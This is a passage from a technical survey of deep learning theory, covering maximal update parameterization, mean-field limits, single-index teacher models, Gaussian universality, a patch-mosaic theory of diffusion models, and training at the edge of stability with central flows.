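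Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a nonlinear network of 200 units is trained to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the units' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues compare the difference to a metal bar that springs back after a weak force and stays bent after a strong one. Nonlinear networks that start with even smaller weights often learn in stages, as deep linear networks do.

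Mean-field theory lacks much of what made the kernel theory attractive. The kernel changes during training, so there is generally no formula for the final prediction, only a differential equation for the distribution of units. Some guarantees remain, such as Chizat and Bach's 2018 proof that an infinitely wide two-layer network reaches the lowest possible loss if its starting weights are diverse enough. But for several years nobody knew how to extend the theory to deeper networks.

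### Signal propagation and Tensor Programs

The extension drew on another line of research with the same name. Poole and colleagues, and later Schoenholz and colleagues, studied how signals pass through a deep network before training. In a wide layer with random weights, the inputs to the hidden units follow a normal distribution, so a simple rule relates the variance in one layer to the variance in the next.

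In a ReLU network whose weights have variance c/N, each layer multiplies the average squared signal by c/2, so this average stays stable only when c is 2. Over 20 layers, it shrinks by a factor of about a million if c is 1 and grows by a factor of about 3,300 if c is 3.

Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers extended such calculations from random networks to networks in training. Yang wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, so that the learning rate, for example, becomes η₀ × width^c. The question is then which exponents allow an infinitely wide network to learn without its signals growing without bound. According to Simon and colleagues, every acceptable choice either keeps the features frozen, as in the kernel limit, or lets them evolve. The maximal update parameterization (μP) is the choice that lets them evolve in every layer.

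A short calculation gives the main idea behind μP. A unit in a hidden layer adds up N signals of typical size 1, each multiplied by a weight. At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the signals, so the terms partly cancel and the total grows only like √N. Weights of typical size 1/√N therefore keep the total near 1. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight according to the signal that passes through it, so the changes reinforce one another and their total effect grows like N.

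The optimizer Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. With η = 0.001, one step can change the unit's total by about 1 at width 1,000, but by about 10 at width 10,000. To keep the effect the same, the wider network needs η = 0.0001. The weights on the network's original inputs do not need this reduction, because the number of inputs does not grow with the width. So no single learning rate is right for all layers as a network grows.

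This suggested a cheaper way to choose the learning rate, which engineers usually set by trial and error. That is too expensive for the largest models. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed finding good settings on a small model and using them unchanged on a large one. A model a tenth as wide has about a hundredth as many parameters, so 100 trial runs on it cost about as much as one run of the large model on the same data.

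They tested the method on machine translation, language models and image classification. In one experiment, they trained transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. Under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, so a rate that suited a small model was too high for a large one. Under μP, the best rate stayed almost the same. This supports the rich limit at finite width, because the theory predicted which settings would transfer.

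### Why the settings transfer at practical widths

According to the theory, the best settings approach a limit as the width grows, but transfer also requires them to approach it quickly. Suppose the best learning rate at width N differs from its limit by a fraction 10/N. At a width of 256, the difference is 4%. If the fraction were 10/√N instead, the difference would be 63%, and a small model would be a poor guide to a large one. Both fractions go to zero, so knowing that a limit exists isn't enough to tell which case holds.

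Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain the method's success. They cite papers by Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025) and Hayou (2025) that partly close the gap. These papers give evidence that a few statistics based on eigenvalues settle quickly as networks widen under μP, and approximately determine the best settings. The question then becomes why those statistics settle so fast, which is easier to test because researchers can measure them directly.

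Transfer is less well understood when something other than width grows, and large models are usually also deeper than small ones and train on more data. Many modern networks are residual, meaning each layer adds its output to a running total. If there are 100 layers and the theorist multiplies each contribution by 1/100, the total changes smoothly from layer to layer. If the factor is 1/√100, or 0.1, the total can wander randomly. Dey and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers in these two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions, and according to Simon and colleagues it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. Some transformers can also grow by adding specialized subnetworks, or "experts", and each such way of growing needs its own scaling rule.

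### Finite width and the order of limits

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida add finite-width corrections to the kernel limit, and feature learning appears in those corrections. In the example network, training multiplies the kernel by √(1 + 1/(sN)²). With the conventional scale, this is approximately 1 + 1/(2N), where 1 is the infinite-width value and 1/(2N) is the correction for finite width.

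The correction is accurate for lazy networks but not for very rich ones. If sN is 1, it predicts that the kernel grows by a factor of 1.5, while the actual factor is 1.41. If sN is 0.1, the predicted factor is 51 and the actual one is 10. The mean-field limit is therefore a better starting point for describing networks that learn features strongly.

A ReLU network with random weights of variance 2/N shows why the corrections for deep networks depend on the ratio of depth L to width N. This variance keeps the average of the squared signal, S, stable across layers, but S can still vary between networks. The average of S² divided by the square of the average of S is (1 + 5/N)^L, or roughly e^(5L/N). A value of 1 means that S is the same in every such network. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, the value is 1.05, so S typically varies by 23% between networks. With 100 layers of 100 units, it is about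 130, and a few networks with enormous signals dominate the average.

The value is 1 at any depth if the width goes to infinity first, but it grows without bound if the depth does. The two limits do not commute, and the answer for a large network depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/N. A similar problem arises with the amount of data. The kernel theorem keeps the dataset fixed as the width grows, so the width eventually far exceeds the number of examples, whereas in practice the dataset is much larger than the width. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of scaling laws will have to let the data and the model grow together.

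This complicates the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that practical networks approximate an infinite one. Simon and colleagues take it to mean that finite size usually makes a network worse but saves data, time, memory and computation. A counterexample would have to be a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way.

Some apparent counterexamples don't meet this standard. Jacot and colleagues found that narrower networks converged faster than wide ones, probably because their kernels grew during training, but a higher learning rate has the same effect. Narrow networks can also outperform the kernel limit because they learn features. This refutes the hypothesis only for the kernel limit, since networks with the mean-field scaling learn features even at infinite width. The standard is hard to apply because a defender of the hypothesis can always hope that some other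 method will provide the benefit. A stronger hypothesis would specify the limit and predict how fast the loss approaches it as width, depth and data grow in fixed proportions.

### A sceptic's revision

*Quick Paper Review* (April 2026) was sceptical of Simon and colleagues' project, but the reviewer revised this view within days. The reviewer had judged infinite-width theory mainly by the kernel limit, which is mathematically beautiful but not how networks learn, and had seen μP as one brilliant person's achievement. After rereading the literature, the reviewer realized that Yang's work had grown out of earlier research on signal propagation. *Maybe I was too harsh* conceded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that proved correct in practice.

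The reviewer did not concede that theorists can explain why networks generalize, which features they learn or why particular architectures work. The reviewer wrote that nothing in the mean-field or Tensor Programs research solves the puzzles that the random-label experiments and Nagarajan and Kolter's example raised, and added in a comment that μP is probably not the main application to AI safety. This seems right, because a rule that keeps signals and updates at a sensible size gives no information about what a network will learn from them.

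Another objection in the first review was that engineers could have found μP by experiment or derived it from a toy model. The short calculation above supports this, since it gives the rule for hidden layers without advanced mathematics. But a simple derivation is easier to find when the answer is known. By 2015, six years before Yang and Hu published μP, engineers were widely using rules for the starting weights that rested on similar estimates. Those rules treated weights and gradients as independent, which is reasonable before training but not after the first step. Finding μP by experiment alone would have been laborious, because the learning rate needs a different exponent in different layers.

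The formal theory adds results that the toy calculation can't, such as the proof that every acceptable scaling leads to either frozen or evolving features. But neither the theory nor the calculation explains why transfer works so well at practical widths. The success of μP is therefore good evidence that reasoning about infinitely wide networks is useful, but weaker evidence that the most elaborate mathematics was necessary.

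## Assuming simple data: Gaussian inputs, known teachers and what natural data add

The scaling rules for wide networks assume almost nothing about the training data. But to calculate what a network learns and how many examples it needs, a theorist has to specify the distribution the examples come from. The true distribution of photographs or text is unknown, so theorists usually assume one that has a formula.

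Theorists often invent the labels as well as the inputs. In a teacher-student model, a fixed function (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a network (the student) learns from the labeled examples. Chizat and colleagues did this when they trained wide networks to imitate one with three hidden units. Because theorists know the teacher exactly, they can measure how close the student's weights have come to it instead of guessing from the loss.

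### Single-index targets and the information exponent

With the simplest teachers, the label depends on the input along only one direction. It is y = g(w·x), where x is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, w is a unit vector, and g is a function of one variable. Statisticians call this a single-index model, and in a multi-index model the label depends on a few directions.

Let the student be a single unit, σ(u·x), whose weight vector u also has length 1. Its progress then reduces to one number, the overlap m = u·w, which is 0 if u and w are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. In 1,000 dimensions, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√1000, or 0.032.

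How fast the overlap grows depends on g. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on are uncorrelated when z is standard normal, and any reasonable g is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The information exponent k is the degree of the first one with a nonzero weight. It is 3 for g(z) = z³ − 3z, but 1 for g(z) = z³, because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z. The degree-k parts of student and teacher have a correlation proportional to mᵏ. For k = 3 and m = 0.032, mᵏ is about 0.00003, so a student that starts at random has very little signal to learn from.

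One-pass gradient descent takes a step on each example and never uses that example again. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, credit Ben Arous and colleagues with the proof that it needs about d^(k−1) examples. (For k = 1 the number is about d.) A rough calculation for k = 3, ignoring constant factors, shows where this comes from:

1. A step of size η raises m by about ηm² on average.
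2. The rest of the step is noise of length about η√d. Rescaling u to length 1 afterwards shrinks m by about η²dm/2.
3. The gain exceeds the loss only if η is at most about m/d, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in 1,000 dimensions.
4. Each example then adds about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ to m, so doubling m from 0.032 takes about a million examples.

As m grows, the signal gets stronger and learning speeds up. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) describes this as a "searching" phase, which uses most of the examples, followed by a "descending" phase in which the overlap rises to 1.

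Damian and colleagues found that one-pass learning on a smoothed version of the loss needs only about d^(k/2) examples. This matches a known lower bound for methods that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input.

The counting argument from the previous section can be used to estimate how many examples a kernel method needs. There are about dᵏ/k! independent polynomials of degree k in d variables, and a kernel method trained on n examples can combine only n functions. To learn most of the target, it therefore needs a number of examples comparable to the number of polynomials. If the teacher is the Hermite polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 dimensions, a kernel method trained on a million examples can account for less than 1% of the target's variance, averaged over possible directions w.

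Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the counts for d = 1,000 are:

| Teacher g(z) | k | One pass | One pass, smoothed loss | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 million | 32,000 | 167 million |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 42 billion |

The table shows how much a network can gain from learning a feature, here the direction w. The advantage is even larger for g(z) = z³, where the student finds the direction from about 1,000 examples, while the kernel still needs more than 100 million to learn the cubic part.

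In their proof, Ben Arous and colleagues rescaled u after every step, which ordinary training does not do. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) warns that this simplification can misrepresent ordinary training in some settings, but proves that one-pass learning without the rescaling also needs at least about d^(k−1) steps. The single-pass assumption matters much more.

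### What changes when examples repeat

Image classifiers usually train on the same data many times. In 2024 several groups, including Dandi and colleagues, showed that training on each example just twice can remove most of the difficulty.

To see how, suppose the student takes two steps in a row on the same example, and that each step simply increases the product of the label and the student's output. The first step adds ηyσ′(u·x)x to u. When the student processes the example again, the input to σ is no longer u·x but

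u·x + ηyσ′(u·x)|x|².

In 1,000 dimensions, |x|² is about 1,000, so with η = 1/1,000 the shift is about yσ′(u·x), which isn't small. The second step multiplies the label by σ′ at this shifted point. Because the shift also depends on the label, the product contains terms in y² and y³ as well as y. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves that training with repetition can therefore behave like one-pass training on transformed labels that have a lower information exponent.

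For the teacher z³ − 3z, the label y has zero correlation with z, but the average of y³z is 324. Cubing the labels thus lowers the exponent from 3 to 1, and the number of examples needed falls from about a million to about a thousand, again up to constant and logarithmic factors. The second step has an equivalent effect, so the labels don't have to be cubed explicitly.

In 2024, Damian and colleagues introduced the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), if this exponent is p, training with two passes over the data needs about d^(p−1) examples, or about d if p is 1 or 2. For any polynomial g, the number needed is roughly proportional to d. Lee and colleagues showed in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*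 (2024) that a two-layer network can also learn from a number of examples that depends on the generative exponent.

If the step size η is too small, the shift is negligible and reuse no longer lowers the count. The generative exponent also doesn't account for every benefit of reuse. For even functions such as z² − 1, the exponent cannot fall below 2, so transforming the labels leaves a logarithmic factor in the count. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) still finds an advantage for reusing the whole dataset in such a case, so another mechanism must be involved.

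The original theorem remains correct for one-pass learning, but reading it as a limit on what gradient descent can learn from Gaussian data would overstate the number of examples needed for z³ − 3z by a factor of a thousand. The assumption that examples are independent also matters. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the information exponent no longer indicates how well gradient descent performs when the learner's choices influence which data it sees next.

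### When Gaussian data can stand in for real data

Theorists also use Gaussian inputs in place of real ones. According to the principle of Gaussian universality, a suitable Gaussian model, usually one with the same mean and covariance, gives the same test error as the real data when the problem is large. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) cites work that successfully applied this principle to kernel regression, random features and some two-layer networks.

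The central limit theorem suggests why this can work. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each +1 or −1. The individual numbers are not Gaussian, but a hidden unit that weights them all equally receives a sum that is nearly Gaussian. After scaling the sum to variance 1, the average of its fourth power is 2.998, compared with 3 for a true Gaussian. If training puts all the unit's weight on one number, the average falls to 1. Universality is therefore most plausible for networks with fixed random features, and can fail when a network learns features that align with a non-Gaussian direction.

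Refinetti and colleagues show such a failure in a single neuron. Its inputs belong to two classes, each filling a different rectangle in a plane, and all other dimensions contain Gaussian noise. Early in training, the neuron's weights point along the difference between the two class means. They then change direction to account for the covariance within each class. Finally, fourth-order statistics, which vanish for Gaussian data, push the weights toward the direction that separates the rectangles perfectly. A Gaussian theory predicts the neuron's test error accurately until these higher-order statistics begin to matter.

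The neuron's decision boundary stays a straight line throughout training, so it never learns a more complicated function. This result therefore differs from that of *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), which found, but did not explain, that networks begin with a nearly linear classifier. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that networks in general use increasingly complex statistics of the data as they train, and point out that this neither implies nor follows from learning increasingly complex functions.

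To test the conjecture on larger networks, they made three imitations of CIFAR-10:

- The first contained samples from ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one class of images.
- The second came from ten generative networks, each trained on one class.
- The third was an existing set of more realistic images from a diffusion model.

They trained the same ResNet on each imitation and on the real images, starting from the same weights each time, and tested each network on real images. The network trained on Gaussian samples matched the one trained on real images for about the first 50 steps. The network trained on the second imitation matched for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on the third for about 2,000.

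At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of one pass through the training set. The standard training run had 200 passes, so a Gaussian theory of this network would be accurate only at the very beginning. The same progression appeared in a two-layer network, other convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet already trained on ImageNet. Because the pretrained ResNet didn't start from random weights, its result is evidence that the Gaussian phase isn't just an effect of random starting weights.

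The evidence for the later stages is less precise. No distribution can match the data's cumulants up to the third or fourth order and have none of higher order, so Refinetti and colleagues had to use generative networks whose errors they could not fully control. The experiments also cover only one dataset. Which statistics were most useful depended on the learner. The two-layer network performed better after training on the Gaussian images than on images from the ten generative networks, but the reverse was true for a small convolutional network.

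### Hierarchies and scaling exponents

Real images and texts have parts made of smaller parts. Simon and colleagues cite several papers by Cagnetta, Sclocchi and others that use hierarchical models of data to capture this.

Suppose a class label expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and each of those into two visible symbols, giving a string of eight. If every expansion has four alternatives, each class has 4⁷ = 16,384 possible strings, and ten classes have 163,840. But with ten symbols at each level, only 120 rules generate all of them. A network could discover the rules from correlations, because pairs of visible symbols that come from the same hidden symbol are correlated with the label in the same way. It could then treat those pairs as equivalent and repeat the process one level up. Independent Gaussian inputs contain no groups like these, so a theory based on them can't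 explain how a network finds them or why several layers might help.

Many theorists also expect the structure of data to explain scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of the number of examples, n. One proposal assumes that a task consists of many skills whose frequencies follow a power law. Suppose the i-th skill comes up with a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), and the network learns a skill after seeing it a fixed number of times. Once the network has learned the K most common skills, its remaining loss is proportional to K^(−0.5). Rarer skills take more examples to come up often enough, so K grows only as n^(2/3). The loss therefore falls as n^(−1/3), and ten times as much data cuts it to 46% of its former value.

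Someone who could measure the 1.5 in real text could predict the exponent without training a network. Simon and colleagues consider such predictions a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and describe a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress toward passing it. Other proposals derive the exponents from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, or from the way a network stores more features than it has units. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and optimizer. Even in the skills example, the prediction assumes that the learner needs the same number of examples for every skill.

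### Predicting individual images

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) use the actual training images and make assumptions about the network rather than the data.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the best possible move depends on the probability that the current noisy image φ came from each training image φᵢ. This probability is proportional to

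exp(−|φ − √a φᵢ|² / (2(1 − a))),

where a rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The image moves toward the average of the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1, and the current value is 0.5. The probability of +1 is 80% when a is 0.5, but over 99.99% when a is 0.9. Moving toward one training image makes that image more probable, which moves the process further toward it, so the process always ends at a training image. A diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of the objective in some systematic way.

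Kamb and Ganguli propose two constraints that apply to convolutional networks: locality, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels, and equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They then calculate the best denoiser under these constraints. It has the same form as before, except that each pixel has its own probabilities, over all patches of all training images instead of over whole images. A new picture can then be a mosaic of patches from different training images.

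Their simplest example is a training set with one black and one white image. The unconstrained denoiser can produce only these two. A denoiser limited to windows of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority color of its window. For images 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, these include all of the roughly 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide.

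To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the median over 100 images for the theory with both constraints and for the unconstrained theory, which only reproduces training images:

| Network | Images | Both constraints | No constraints |
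|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | MNIST (digits) | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | CelebA (faces) | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ResNet, wrap-around edges | MNIST (digits) | 0.77 | 0.15 |
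| U-Net with self-attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last column matters because some image sets are easy to match. On FashionMNIST, even a theory that can't produce anything new reaches 0.80 for the U-Net, so the 0.93 there is less impressive than the 0.95 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10.

The agreement drops where the constraints don't fit the architecture. In the ResNet, a pixel's output can depend on a window of at most 17 × 17 pixels. The U-Net's window can cover the whole 32 × 32 image, so its output at a pixel can also depend on where that pixel is. This is useful for faces, since eyes and mouths tend to be in the same places. Dropping equivariance and keeping only locality raises the agreement for the U-Net on CelebA from 0.85 to 0.90. Self-attention lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly, which violates locality. In many of these cases, the network's image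 looks like a coherent object carved out of the mosaic that the theory predicts.

The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the window is less than about five pixels wide, so part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs the trousers already have.

Kamb and Ganguli fitted the window size at each stage to each trained network rather than predicting it, but for the network with self-attention they reused the ResNet's values. They ran the formula in 20 steps, yet for unexplained reasons it agreed better with networks that took 150 steps than with networks that took 20. Neither problem seems serious enough to explain the match on individual images, because a single window size per stage gives little freedom to fit thousands of pixel values.

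A more basic limitation is that the formula needs every training patch, about 51 million for CIFAR-10, or a tenth as many if the class is given. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts the close match but looks for a simpler description that depends on the data only through a few parameters. Kamb and Ganguli explain how a network turns training images into new ones, but not which properties of the images matter.

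Other researchers dispute how much the two constraints explain. Lukoianov and colleagues attribute the variety of generated images mainly to the statistics of the data, according to *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), which rejects both explanations as incomplete. In that paper's experiments with 1,000 training images, changing the number of channels (the width of the layers) made the generated images less sharp, and changing how the network treats the image's edges also altered them. Kamb and Ganguli's theory can account for the effect of edge treatment, but their formula does not include the number of channels.

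### The case for a theory of data

The Gaussian theories fail where natural data have more structure, which may be a reason for theorists to mainly study data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that structure in the data shapes structure inside the network, which determines how the network generalizes. They cite small language models that first learn which words tend to follow each other, then longer word sequences, and later more complex patterns such as nested parentheses. They worry that most methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by changing the training data, although nobody can say in detail what a given change does inside the network.

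The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* who attributed most of the complexity to the data compared learning theory to the physics of single neurons. To keep a brain from falling silent or having a seizure, each firing neuron must trigger one other on average. This is true and useful, but it explains little about what the brain computes. The commenter thought most successes of deep learning theory were at this level, but also admitted that a theory of data hardly exists yet. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but we have no principled way to tell this from the three tasks' loss functions.

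The commenter cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that generalization must reflect structure shared by the training data and the new task. The reviewer replied that generalization must equally reflect the learner's preferences, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give the learner a role, discussing idealized learners that can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate but complicated one. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) divides the learner's role between the architecture, which determines the available functions, and the optimizer, which selects one of them.

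The reviewer's reply seems right, and the single-index model gives the clearest evidence for it. Using each example a second time reduces the number of examples needed from a million to a thousand, even though the distribution of the data is unchanged. Similarly, the ResNet and the U-Net learned from the same photographs of faces, but only the U-Net made much use of where the eyes and mouths were. A statistical description of the photographs would include that regularity, but not which network would use it.

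Simon and colleagues want a theory of data alongside a theory of learning. They ask which few statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns, and whether these statistics differ between networks and between stages of training. Refinetti and colleagues' results suggest that they do for CIFAR-10.

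## Idealizing the learning algorithm: small steps and Bayesian learners

The reuse of examples shows that a theory can describe the data correctly and still go wrong by idealizing the learning algorithm. Many theories simplify the algorithm by assuming that each training step is small relative to the curvature of the loss. Singular learning theory goes further and replaces gradient descent with a learner that draws its weights from a probability distribution.

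### How large a step can be

Suppose the loss is ½s(w − w₀)², where w₀ is the best value of the weight and s is the curvature. The slope is s(w − w₀), so one step of size η multiplies the error w − w₀ by 1 − ηs. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means s must be below 2/η.

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If s is 15, each step multiplies the error by −0.5. The weight jumps across the minimum at every step, but after ten steps the error is about a thousandth of what it was. If s is 25, the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps the error is about 58 times larger. Gradient flow converges in both cases, and faster when s is 25, so it wrongly predicts convergence when s is above the limit.

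The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction, given by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Many convergence proofs assume that the sharpness never exceeds some value ℓ. Each gradient descent step with learning rate η then lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared length of the gradient, a standard result that Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) use as their starting point in *Self-Stabilization*. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.025 if ℓ is 15. If ℓ is 25, it is −0.025, and the result no longer guarantees that the loss falls.

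### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of networks during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples, so random sampling could not have caused any of the effects they saw. One of their main test networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10.

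With a small step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose during almost all of training but never reached its limit of 600. With a step size of 0.01, it rose to its limit of 200. The weights then jumped back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic formula predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

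Two further experiments show that the step size sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. In the first, cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training made the sharpness immediately rise again until it reached the new limit. The second used Polyak momentum, in which each step adds a fraction β of the previous step. The limit for a quadratic loss is then (2 + 2β)/η, where η is the step size, and the sharpness leveled off there too.

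The pattern held for eleven architectures trained on the same images, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and a deep linear network trained on Gaussian data. Simon and colleagues list it among their simple empirical laws, along with the power laws for the loss.

Taking smaller steps avoids the edge but can be very slow. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG image network trained on all of CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and at least 16,622 steps to finish. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished in 329 steps. The sharpness limit at that step size is 12.5, so the sharpness only has to double before training reaches the edge.

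The usual premise of convergence proofs is therefore false for these networks at any step size people would want to use. The common advice that the best step size is 1 divided by the current sharpness is also false. When Cohen and colleagues tried this rule, it did much worse than a fixed step size based on the sharpness at the start of training, even though the fixed step size often made the loss rise.

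However, the sharpness rises much less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In the kernel limit it doesn't rise at all, because the kernel and the curvature stay constant, so a step size that is safe at the start remains safe. The assumption of small steps is thus most accurate for lazy networks, which are poor models of real ones for other reasons. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness often drops near the end of training. When each step uses only a small random batch of examples, as in nearly all practical training, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value. Larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

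Gradient flow also remains useful before the edge of stability. For many of the networks, though not the transformer or the deep linear network, gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η.

### Why training does not diverge

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot explain how training survives. A loss with two weights can:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ½y.

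The curvature along x is y. When x is small, the loss falls as y grows, so gradient descent pushes the curvature up. One step of size η changes the weights to

x′ = (1 − ηy)x and y′ = y − ½η(x² − 1).

Let η be 0.1 and start at x = 1 and y = 25. At first x grows almost as it would on the quadratic with s = 25, from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25. But y falls whenever x² is above 1, and it falls faster as the swings get larger. After seven steps x has reached −9.7 and y has dropped to 16.4, below the limit of 20. Two steps later x has shrunk to −1.1, and soon y begins to rise.

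Damian and colleagues show that the same mechanism operates in general. If the weights are displaced by a distance x along the sharpest direction, the gradient gains an extra term of ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. A step against this term lowers the sharpness that caused the oscillation, an effect they call self-stabilization. The extra term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which standard analyses drop because they approximate the loss by a quadratic.

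The resulting equations for x and the excess sharpness are a version of the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model. They imply that gradient descent stays close to the path of a different algorithm, which lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

Damian and colleagues proved this for a limited number of steps, assuming that only one direction is unstable and that something keeps pushing the sharpness up. Why the sharpness of neural networks keeps rising is still largely unexplained. In experiments with an MLP, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, their equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, while gradient flow drifted steadily away from the real weights. Some runs, especially with the logistic loss, required a more general version of the equations, and training looked much more chaotic once several directions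 were unstable.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle several unstable directions by giving up on the individual oscillations and describing only the average path. Averaged over the oscillations, the displacement x is zero but x² is not, so the average weights follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x² and one unit of time is one step.

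They find σ² without calculating any oscillation. Since the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, σ² must have the value that cancels the upward push. In the two-weight example, y stays constant on average only if the average of x² is 1, so σ² is 1. The oscillations then raise the average loss by σ²/η, or 10, above the loss at the average weights. With several unstable directions, a matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow matches gradient flow.

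The central flow separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the weights faster along their path, but it also lowers the limit on sharpness, which changes the path they take. The central flow also shows that the loss at the average weights never rises, even while the measured loss jumps up and down.

To test the theory, Cohen and colleagues started an optimizer and its central flow from the same weights and ran them side by side. They used six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer, a language-style transformer and the sequence model Mamba. The image networks learned a subset of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort short sequences. In one run with the vision transformer, the sharpness reached its limit after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction became unstable at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout but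 moved far from gradient flow. The theory also predicted the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction and the smoothed loss curve.

Cohen and colleagues derived a similar central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum and gives each weight its own step size. RMSProp takes larger steps where the curvature is low, and its oscillations push it toward such regions. When they removed this push from the flow, the loss fell more slowly. Traditional theory cannot describe this effect because it treats curvature as a fixed property of the problem.

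The match gets worse as the learning rate increases. It is also worse with ReLU units than with smooth activations, worse after very large spikes, and often worse with cross-entropy loss. Calculating the flow takes so much compute that Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks. They expect it to hold for larger ones because the edge of stability looks the same at larger scales, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. The bigger gap is that the theory does not cover momentum or training on small batches. With random batches, it isn't clear that the weights oscillate around any single smooth path.

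The derivation is also informal. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for a limit in which it becomes exact. Berthier keeps the step size η fixed, because if it went to zero, 2/η would go to infinity and training would never reach the edge. The loss is assumed to be a steep-sided valley plus a small term, of size ε, that moves the weights along the valley floor. If ε is 0.0001, the weights jump across the valley at every step, self-stabilization takes on the order of 100 steps, and movement along the valley on the order of 10,000. As ε goes to zero, the timescales of these three processes separate, and the central flow describes the slowest process.

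Berthier presents this as a strongly supported conjecture because the method does not bound the error. The method also assumes that the weights stay in the stable part of the valley, which is false in some artificial examples. As with infinite width, the result depends on which limit the theorist takes.

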